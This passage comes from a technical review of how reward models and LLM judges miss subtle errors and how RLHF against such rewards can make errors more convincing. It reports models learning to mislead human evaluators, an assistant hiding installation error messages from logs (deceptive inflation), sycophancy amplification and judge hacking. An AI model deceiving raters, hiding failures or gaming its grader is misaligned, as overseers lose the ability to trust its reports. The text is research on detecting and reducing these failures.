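The two frontier models did not show the pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 was only somewhat better at rejecting Python code than at rejecting long wrong proofs, and GPT-5.2 was about equally poor at both. The Python code may compute the right answer to the underlying problem, so perhaps these models gave it credit for that and overlooked the requirement for a Lean proof. Opus had also written the wrong answers or the comments defending them, which may have made its results unrepresentative. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

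### Scoring each step

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two open process reward models on altered solutions to maths problems. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so the researchers used its score for the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, so they used its lowest step score.

The reward barely changed, usually by less than 0.1, when GPT-4o reworded, lengthened or shortened a solution without changing its reasoning. These models therefore seem largely insensitive to length, unlike many scalar reward models. Since the edits added no flaws, the result doesn't show how the models treat typos or broken formatting.

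The response to altered logic was much less consistent:

| Change | Skywork | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Pair the solution with a different question | Reward usually fell by about 0.8 | Reward mostly stayed the same |
| Insert a false assumption into the reasoning | Varied, with weaker penalties overall | Fell by 1 in many cases, hardly changed in many others |

Answering the wrong question is a very conspicuous flaw, but Qwen usually did not penalise it. Its training may explain this, since a model that looks for the first wrong step may find nothing to penalise when every step follows from the one before. Skywork detected this flaw but penalised false assumptions less severely.

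The unchanged rewards for false assumptions call for caution, because the solutions came from a benchmark that includes reasoning that already contains errors. If the researchers altered some of those flawed solutions too, the rewards may have been close to zero from the start, with little room to fall.

### Where the results agree

The next table collects results for different graders. The studies define detection differently, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

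| Study | Grader | Flaws and detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doddapaneni and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, plain scoring | Incoherent text 90%, wrong calculation 75%, related falsehood 48%, missing fact 36%, misspellings 20% | Up to 29% of harmless edits |
| Ghafouri | Six judges with the full record | Wrong unit 99%, tenfold dose error 93%, misreported value 49% | 6% of clean runs |
| Fox and colleagues | Best of eight designs | Missing fact 8% | 7% of original notes |
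| Ulusan and colleagues | CompassJudger-14B | Python 100%, long wrong proof 2% | Not applicable, since the judge compares pairs |
| Bologna and colleagues | Several judges with the original report | Most invented findings found, multiple omissions undercounted | Not reported |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Two process reward models | Mismatched question caught by one model, false assumptions caught inconsistently by both | Rewording usually moves the reward by less than 0.1 |

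These results don't support a general rule that judges punish flaws more when people find them conspicuous. The rule holds for pervasive bad grammar, sarcasm, incoherent text and the weaker judges of formal proofs, but not for misspellings, bland wording or Qwen's treatment of solutions to the wrong question.

A more consistent pattern is that judges detect wrong or added content better than missing content. This holds for the clinical notes, the planted radiology errors, the FBI benchmark's factual questions, and the earlier study of class diagrams, where judges missed removed attributes most often. In Ghafouri's study, too, judges detected wrong patients, units, doses and codes better than skipped checks or orders the agent never placed. The main exceptions are the naturally occurring radiology errors and the misreported clinical values, which judges missed even though the contradiction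 was in the text.

Fox and colleagues suggest that omissions are harder for a judge to catch because they leave no text to check. An omission can be as harmful as a false statement, as when a medical note leaves out an allergy. A test that plants only false statements will therefore tend to overstate how many serious errors a judge can catch.

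## What training against an uneven reward produces

The tests described so far used fixed sets of answers. During training, the policy writes the answers, and each round of scores changes what it writes next. If the reward model deducts much more for conspicuous flaws than for subtle ones, training changes the mix of errors and sometimes makes subtle errors more common than before training.

### Two flaws and two penalties

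For each prompt, the policy that maximises the usual training objective (average reward minus $\beta$ times drift) is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting policy and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, one can rewrite the objective as $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula gives the direction of the change.

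Suppose two flaws occur independently, each in 20% of the starting policy's answers. The conspicuous one lowers the score by 3.66 points and the subtle one by 0.41, the penalties derived earlier for flaws that raters notice 95% and 20% of the time. A flaw with starting rate $p$ and penalty $\Delta$ ends up with the rate

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, training reduces the conspicuous flaw to about 0.6% of answers but the subtle one only to about 14%. Subtle flaws make up half of all flaws before training and about 96% afterwards.

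The policy has still improved, since the average answer now contains 0.15 flaws instead of 0.40. But the raters would overestimate the improvement, because they would notice 85% fewer flaws when the true number fell by 63%. They would also miss 77% of the remaining flaws, compared with 42.5% of the flaws before training.

Now suppose the subtle flaw always comes with confident wording, and the reward model adds one point for that wording. Answers with the flaw then score 0.59 points higher than answers without it, and the flaw's rate rises from 20% to about 31%. The raters would still notice 70% fewer flaws than before training, because the conspicuous ones have almost disappeared.

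In the first case, subtle errors remain because training reduces them too slowly. In the second, training encourages them. Lowering $\beta$ lets the policy optimize the reward more strongly, which reduces subtle errors in the first case and increases them in the second.

| $\beta$ | Conspicuous flaw | Subtle flaw | Subtle flaw with confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 20% |
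| 2 | 4% | 17% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 14% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 10% | 45% |
| 0.1 | practically 0% | 0.4% | 99% |

A developer who sees only leftover errors could in principle train harder. If the reward encourages the errors, training harder makes things worse.

### When an error becomes more common

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a general rule from the same formula. An error becomes more common on a prompt exactly when the answers that contain it have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than the answers that don't. When the training pressure is weak, the rule reduces to comparing the two groups' average rewards. When it is strong, a few flawed answers with very high scores can be enough to make the error more common.

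The rule compares the flawed answers with everything else the policy writes, not just with the correct answer. This matters most on hard questions. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 10% of the time, gives an obviously wrong answer 45% of the time and a subtly wrong one 45% of the time. With the same two penalties and $\beta = 1$, correct answers rise to 24% and obviously wrong ones fall to 3%, but subtly wrong ones rise to 73%. The reward model ranks every subtly wrong answer below the correct one, so its kill rate is perfect. Subtle errors still become more common because they score far better than the obvious errors they replace. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy would answer correctly 93% of the time, so this increase is reversible, unlike the one caused by confident wording.

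Pairs of correct and flawed answers are therefore not enough to predict the effect of training. They measure the penalty for the flaw with everything else held fixed, but the effect of training also depends on other features that tend to accompany the flaw in the policy's own answers.

Shapira and colleagues tested their rule on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had a higher average reward. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the rule predicts.

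### Training that made errors more convincing to people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on people. Evaluators checked a model's work on two tasks with known answers, before and after the model's training.

In the first task, from the QuALITY dataset, the model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chooses between two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, from APPS, the model writes a Python program to solve a problem. Ten students with programming experience could run their own tests and had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did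 not know which version of the model they were checking.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest unit tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly write a few simple tests.

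| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators approved more of the answers, but the answers were hardly more often correct. The headline results are increases of 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 on APPS in the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted. The paper calls this share the false-positive rate, and in the terms used here it is one minus the hit rate.

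An increase in this rate does not by itself prove that training encouraged convincing errors. In the worked example, raters missed a larger share of flaws after training even though both kinds of flaw had become rarer. A similar shift is less likely to explain the result here because the number of wrong answers barely fell, and the researchers calculated the rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The errors on those questions became more convincing, so the result can't be due to easier questions dropping out.

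Greater leniency doesn't fully explain the result either. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. If about half of the answers are correct, leniency alone cannot raise the error rate above about 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

The evaluators' comments suggest that before training, the model's invented quotations were sometimes irrelevant and some of its arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the invented quotations supported its chosen answer and the arguments were consistent. Its faulty programs had fewer of the bugs that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list, and were harder to follow. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3%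 of the full set.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models on the true reward, which was 1 for a correct choice or a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. They repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the 250 questions for each task. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the larger increase.

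### A critique of the experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique published by ICLR Blogposts, found serious problems in the QuALITY code. The training program cut each story off so early that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, not the story. When the critics reran the training, the model learned to choose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

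The critics then gave the full stories to both the policy and the general reward model. They also switched to a newer language model that could take inputs that long, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original policy's had stayed at about 50%. When the critics shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The shortened stories therefore don't account for the whole difference.

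These are strong reasons not to treat the QuALITY figures as an estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. A developer would normally let the reward model read the document that the answers are about. The original experiment is better understood as an extreme case of an uneven reward, in which the reward model could judge how an argument sounded but had no story to check it against. Wen replied to the critics that the human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either.

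The critics did not repeat the human study, so they did not overturn the finding that the trained model's wrong answers fooled people more often. They also reran only one of the three settings. In the programming task, they found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have favoured dense programs that are hard to read, but nobody has rerun the human evaluation without it.

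### Similar results with model judges

Several 2026 experiments replace human evaluators with model judges, which makes controlled comparisons cheaper. In Zhou (2026), *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, one model wrote answers to grade-school maths problems, judged them without a reference answer, and trained itself to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. After training, the wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average and neatly structured, with mistakes in the arithmetic. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers than before.

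As in the human study, the total number of errors barely changed, so convincing errors had replaced unconvincing ones. When Zhou used the known answers as the reward and changed nothing else, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy did not widen.

The size of the effect depends on how often the policy is wrong. The judge can wrongly accept only wrong answers, so the gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy cannot exceed the error rate. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a format that left little room for reasoning. When the model reasoned step by step and was right 76–88% of the time, the gap was only about 9 to 13 points.

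*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives an example of the kind of error the judge missed. The policy solved a word problem correctly until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Training on the judge's verdicts did not improve this policy's accuracy on new problems, while training on the known answers raised it by 5.4 percentage points. A smaller policy showed no clear gain with either reward, so in that case the judge may not have been the obstacle.

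*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a robotics experiment, CriticHack, in which training against a learned reward model raised a robot's success rate by 10.2 percentage points but also raised the rate of failures involving the wrong object by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised the success rate without a significant increase in those failures.

The same paper reports a case in which errors became harder to detect although nobody had optimised against the judge. In one type of failure, an object hovers in place. A fixed judge accepted 31.1% of these failures before the policy improved and 50.0% of those that remained afterwards. A larger share of the remaining failures had the object hovering below the rim of a tray, where the judge nearly always missed them. A rising miss rate can therefore be a side effect of general improvement, so developers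 also need to count the errors to tell whether training encouraged them.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Some errors are subtle because the rater never sees the evidence for them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the rater sees only part of what happens when the policy acts, for example through a log file. The rater forms a belief about what happened and prefers whichever course of events seems better given that belief.

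Write $J$ for a policy's true average performance and $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ for the average performance that raters would infer from what they see. Ordinary RLHF, given unlimited comparisons and observations without random noise, selects the policy with the highest $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$. The difference between the two quantities is

$$J_{\mathrm{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

where $\bar{E}^+$ is the average amount by which raters overestimate performance and $\bar{E}^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate it.

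Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF selects a policy that is not the best, and the best policy does not look best to raters, the selected policy must have at least one of two faults compared with the best one. In deceptive inflation, it looks better because raters overestimate it more. In overjustification, raters underestimate it less because it spends effort on making a good impression, but it performs worse. This follows because the selected policy has a higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so its $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$ must be larger, which requires a larger $\bar{E}^+$ or a smaller $\bar{E}^-$.

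The paper's main example is an assistant that installs software. It can add a short command that hides error messages, so a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. If the rater thinks hidden errors are unlikely, they prefer a clean log to one with an error message, and training rewards hiding the error. In a second example, the assistant produces a long log the user doesn't want, because a sceptical rater would otherwise assume it had skipped the work. In small simulations with an artificial rater, the policy switched between these behaviours almost exactly where the theory predicted.

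"Deceptive" here describes an effect on raters' beliefs and does not require intent. In Mohammadi's refund-desk test, the judge treated hidden faults the same as clean runs, which gives a policy no reason to add faults. The rater here scores the hidden failure above the visible one, so a policy trained against it has a reason to hide failures.

### Errors that leave the reward unchanged

*Reward Blindness* (Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that do not change the reward, in models that translate questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. A common reward is 1 if the query returns the right result and 0 otherwise. If the question is how many female students are enrolled, a query that brings in an unnecessary table of courses may return the right number and earn full reward, although it is slower and may break when the database changes.

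They define a reward's sensitivity to an error $e$ as the difference in average reward between queries with the error and queries without it:

$$\mathrm{RES}(R, e) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid e] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{no } e]\,\big|$$

The training methods considered here make a query more likely if its reward is above average and less likely if it is below. By the Reward Blindness theorem, when the reward's sensitivity to an error is zero, queries with the error and queries without it both have an average reward equal to the overall mean. Training then does not systematically remove or add the error. The error can still become more or less common by chance, or because it tends to occur with something that does affect the reward.

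At the start of training in the simulations, 20% of queries had an unnecessary or wrong table connection and 30% had a wrong filter condition. When connection errors never changed the query's result, their rate was still 20% after 2,000 training steps, while the rate of filter errors had fallen to 0.4%. When 30% of connection errors changed the result, the rate of connection errors fell to 5.4% by step 500. The simulations adjusted the two error probabilities directly and did not train a language model, so they illustrate the theorem more than they test it.

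Because sensitivity is defined as an absolute value, it does not distinguish errors that training leaves in place from errors that training encourages. A sensitivity of 0.59 could mean that the reward penalises the error by 0.59 points or, as with the confident wording above, that it favours the error by the same amount. Predicting the effect of training therefore requires the signed value.

### When a blind spot matters less

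A reward model can score a flawed answer wrongly without doing much damage. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) use a simplified mathematical model of a policy to sort reward errors by their effect on training. Two types are usually benign. If a bad answer gets too high a score but still scores below the policy's current average, training generally makes it less likely. And if the policy almost never produces an answer, that answer's score has little influence. The second result holds only for a fixed amount of training and weakens quickly as training gets longer, so developers should recheck whether the answer is still rare.

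Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose the policy starts out much more likely to give a mediocre answer than the best one. Training on the true reward can make it concentrate on the mediocre answer and stay there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a very low score moves the policy straight towards the best one.

The same mechanism makes small penalties for subtle errors more worrying. An answer that loses only 0.41 points for one wrong number scores nearly as high as a perfect answer. If the policy produces such answers far more often than correct ones, it may settle on them, even though correct ones score higher. Shang and colleagues observed something similar when they trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once and gave half credit for each. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned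 only that one, while a reward for following both could teach it both.

They used these ideas to adjust the ranking accuracy that benchmarks report. Their harm-aware accuracy also forgives a wrong ranking if the worse answer scores below the average reward of the policy's own answers, $\bar{V}(x)$. For a better answer $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, a comparison counts as correct if

$$r(x, y^-) < \max\{\,r(x, y^+),\ \bar{V}(x)\,\}$$

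Suppose a reward model scores an answer with the right dosage 1.0 and one with the wrong dosage 1.2. The measure counts this mistake if the policy's answers average a reward of 0, but not if they average 3.0, because training will then push the policy away from both answers.

Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each and used another reward model as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Harm-aware accuracy is also unlikely to treat many subtle errors as harmless. A fluent answer with one wrong fact resembles the policy's typical output, so it will often score near or above the average, whereas garbled text will usually score well below it.

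The effect of training also depends on whether the grader's blind spot has a pattern. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models in 814 runs to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One artificial grader used a fixed but arbitrary rule that accepted 35% of wrong answers. The model memorised individual mistakes that this grader accepted but learned nothing general from them. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new questions, the rate expected by chance.

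Patterns that the model could recognise did spread. Training with a grader that rewarded long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. Another judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. When tested on questions not used in training, the model trained with that judge refused to give 98% of such capitals that it could previously name. If the same is true of subtle factual errors, a reward model that misses scattered wrong dates is less dangerous than one that misses a whole class of dosage errors or favours a confident tone.

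Scattered misses still do harm. One of Yue and Vance's models gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions when trained with a lenient judge, compared with 11 when the answer key supplied the reward, because it never learned to withhold answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect graders, reports an experiment in which judges that were right at most 81% of the time left a policy worse than it started, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. Those thresholds come from one setting and may not hold in others.

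A measured blind spot matters little if the flaw is harmless, as an unnecessary table in a query often is, or if the policy rarely makes the error and training does not make it more common. To check the second condition, a developer can have people with reliable references label samples of the policy's answers at several points during training, then track how often the error occurs and compare the average reward of answers with and without it. This should be done separately for each kind of question, since Yue and Vance found that overall accuracy and refusal rates looked normal while their model was refusing nearly every question in one category.

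## Making subtle errors count: references, critics and retraining

If a grader deducts too little for subtle errors, its developer can give it evidence, have another model point out errors, change what the reward measures, or retrain the reward model. Any of these can increase false alarms as well as the number of errors caught, and in preference labels the false alarms cancel the benefit.

Suppose a judge labels training pairs by checking each answer separately. It flags a flawed answer with probability $H$ and its clean parent with probability $F$. If it flags only one of them, it prefers the other, and if it flags both or neither, it picks at random. The correct answer then wins with probability

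$$P = \frac{1 + H - F}{2}$$

This is also the judge's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed answers it flags and the share of correct answers it passes. A reward model fitted to these labels learns a gap of $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, as before. If the judge flags 20% of wrong dosages and no correct ones, the gap is 0.41. Flagging 60% of wrong dosages raises the gap to 1.39 if the judge still flags no correct ones, but the gap stays at 0.41 if it also flags 40% of correct ones.

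### Showing the grader the source

Some errors cannot be detected from the answer alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The answer said that the retrieved passages did not settle the cost, although one of them gave a price range per square foot. A judge given only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts, but it flagged the error when it was also given the passages.

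They ran the same judges with and without the source document on several public datasets. On 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents, three judges had balanced accuracies of 0.57 to 0.59 without the document and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. The most expensive judge did worse without the document than the cheapest did with it, despite costing 10 to 17 times as much. By the formula above, a reward model would learn a gap of 0.35 from the best result without the document and 1.24 from the worst result with it.

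The benefit of showing the source depended on where the evidence for an error was. Before scoring, the researchers sorted 49 types of error by how much of the evidence lay outside the answer. Showing the source raised the share of errors found by 21 percentage points on average when all the evidence was outside, and lowered it by 10 points when all of it was inside. Sources should therefore help most with plausible false statements, which graders tend to miss, and do little for typos. The exact figures are uncertain because the losses came from two sets of translations, and some of the gains depend on how generously one matches a judge's complaints to the errors people marked. On one dataset, a stricter matching rule eliminated the gain.

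In news summaries, the source mainly reduced false alarms. The last column applies the formula above to the balanced accuracy.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | False sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 | 0.26 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 | 1.20 |
| A correct reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 | 0.21 |
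| The article and the reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 | 0.48 |

Giving the judge a correct summary along with the article undid most of the benefit. Good summaries of the same article include different details, so the judge probably treated true sentences as unsupported when the reference summary left them out. On questions with a single right answer, a reference answer raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919, although part of that gain came from the judge simply recognising a matching answer.

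The judge can work from a small part of the source. In one test, it saw only the three sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source, and found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, with slightly more false alarms. Numbering the sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint reduced false alarms from 3.4 to 2.9 per correct answer and barely affected the hit rate. The source does have to match the question, since using one from a different question raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer.

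False alarms do the most damage when a model acts on them. Kumar and colleagues had models revise answers that met 84% of the requirements in their instructions. After feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, the answers met only 70%, because the revisions fixed 90 unmet requirements but broke 331 that the answers had met. Telling the models to revise without feedback raised the figure from 84% to 87%. Feedback from a judge that had seen the instructions did little better, raising it to 88%.

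### When a record replaces checking

Supplied evidence is often incomplete, and judges may rely on it instead of looking for errors themselves. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with internet technical standards, which newer standards often replace. Four judges checked whether answers cited a standard that was still in force on a given date. They received the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards. In some conditions, they also received a line from a record of replacements.

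With a complete record, the judges caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught. It also counts false alarms among 48 correct answers that cited a standard that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

| Judge | Caught: no record | Caught: incomplete record | Caught: record with a warning | False alarms in the same three conditions |
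|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6, 0, 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8, 0, 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9, 4, 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6, 0, 1 |

Gemini could identify nearly all of these errors from the abstracts, but with the incomplete record it caught only one. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not restore the lost detections. When warned that the record might omit replacements, three judges recovered most of them, but their false alarms also returned. The record was right about every standard behind those false alarms, so the judges seem to have gone back to relying on the abstracts instead of weighing both kinds of evidence.

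Some of the misses occurred even though the judge had detected the problem. When Shah and colleagues let the judges report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini reported one for 14 of the 24 outdated citations. The other three judges rarely or never used the option.

These results come from one collection of documents and a few items, but they suggest that developers who give a grader a database should delete some entries and check whether the grader still catches the errors those entries would have revealed. If it doesn't, any gap in the database could let errors go unpenalized, and a policy can learn to exploit gaps that follow a pattern, such as the absence of all recent changes to drug guidelines.

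### Critics that point out errors

Developers can also leave the decision to people and use a model to flag possible errors. The best-known early example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI built on GPT-4 and described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, explained each one, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

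Training on inserted bugs worked much better than training only on unaltered code. Contractors who knew about a specific bug agreed more on which critique was better, which probably gave the critic a clearer training signal.

The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT. For errors that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

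The models also invented many more problems than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. OpenAI could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and adding a bonus to each one's score for every passage it criticised. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. Their critiques contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's but more than those written by people working alone.

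McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and some contractors may have believed a problem it invented, so these figures don't show that critics quadruple the catch rate.

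If a critic raises the share of wrong dosages that raters catch from 20% to 60%, but raters also start flagging 20% of correct answers, the gap increases only to 0.85 by the formula above. OpenAI did not test whether labels made with a critic's help produced a better policy.

Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4, so the comparison between CriticGPT and human reviewers is mainly of historical interest. In much of the later work, the reward model writes the critique itself and then chooses an answer. People no longer need to read each critique, but they also lose the chance to reject problems the model invented.

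### Rewarding factual accuracy

Developers can make accuracy the reward instead of improving a general score. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) retrieved passages for each answer from web pages collected in advance, then used a language model to check whether the passages contradicted the answer. The reward is 0 if the model finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. A subtle error therefore lowers the reward as much as a glaring one, provided that the passages contradict it and the model detects the contradiction.

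In their main experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and with two alternatives, VeriScore and a model judge. VeriScore is based on the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports, and the model judge rates overall quality from 0 to 10. The first two columns of numbers show error rates.

| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Quality of open-ended answers (AlpacaEval) |
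|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Model judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Contradiction found or not | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Training on the judge's overall rating made long answers slightly less accurate. In one example, correcting an answer's only factual error raised the judge's rating by just 0.1 points.

With the two-valued reward, the model learned no new facts but mostly stopped making low-confidence claims. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6). On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, it declined to answer 55% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, while right ones fell only from about 20% to 18%.

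This reward has a loophole, since an answer can avoid contradictions by including almost no information. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was too low, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers. The reward also doesn't account for severity, so a trivial date error lowers it as much as a wrong dosage, and leaving out a drug allergy doesn't lower it at all.

Other factuality rewards have done poorly in independent tests. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five training methods, not including the two-valued reward, and could not fully reproduce any of the published results. When they applied all five methods to the same model, none produced a substantial gain. Only two improvements were statistically significant, and both appeared only after the researchers filtered out irrelevant claims. One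 was a gain of 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other came from a model whose biographies had shrunk to about one sentence.

One of the rewards shows how true statements can hide false ones. If an answer makes $T$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, the main term of the reward is

$$\frac{S}{1+T}$$

An answer with five true claims and five false ones scores 5/11, or 0.45. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises the score to 15/21, or 0.71, without correcting any errors. The reward has a separate term for relevance, but that term had little influence. Of the biographies written by the model trained on this reward, 36% contained true but irrelevant claims.

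The five rewards also ranked different answers highest. One of them ranked the untrained model's answers above those of the model trained with that reward. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results also lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points and changed the ranking of the methods.

Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims. On the claims where they agreed, the automatic checker was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A factuality reward based on this checker would penalise many true statements, perhaps because the search failed to find support for them. The reproductions used a fairly small model and less training than the original papers, so the methods may work better at full scale.

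### Retraining on the differences that matter

A reward model can choose the right answer for the wrong reason, and rewarding it only for correct choices can make this worse. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that writes out its reasoning. The model first lists the differences between two answers and labels each one material or immaterial. Factual errors, bad reasoning and ignored instructions are material, while length and decoration are immaterial unless the user asked about them. The model then turns the material differences into criteria, judges both answers on each criterion and picks a winner.

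During reinforcement learning, the reward is the product of two numbers. The first is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it isn't. The second is the fraction of a reference list of differences and criteria that the model found. If the verdict is correct and the model found one of four items, the reward is 0.25. Each statement can match only one item, and extra statements don't count, so the model gains nothing from vague or endless lists.

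| Training | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy | Correct verdicts without matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Then rewarding correct verdicts | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
| Then rewarding verdicts and reasons | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

Rewarding only the verdict nearly doubled the share of unsupported correct verdicts. It also lowered accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model. The RM-Bench figure averages over pairs with matching and mismatched styles, so the improvement in the last row could come from detecting more errors, relying less on style, or both. A language model wrote the reference lists, so the method can't teach the reward model to find errors that this language model missed.

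*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) supervises a reward model's judgments on individual criteria. A separate model compares two answers on one criterion without being shown the final verdict, and the reward model is rewarded for agreeing with it. With the full method, which also trains the reward model to choose better criteria, 65.8% of its judgments on individual criteria were correct, compared with 54.3% after training on verdicts alone. The accuracy of its final verdicts rose much less, from 74.9% to 76.7%. One possible reason is that final verdicts are scored against human preferences, so detecting an error that people overlooked doesn't improve the reward model's score.

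### Less style bias is not better error detection

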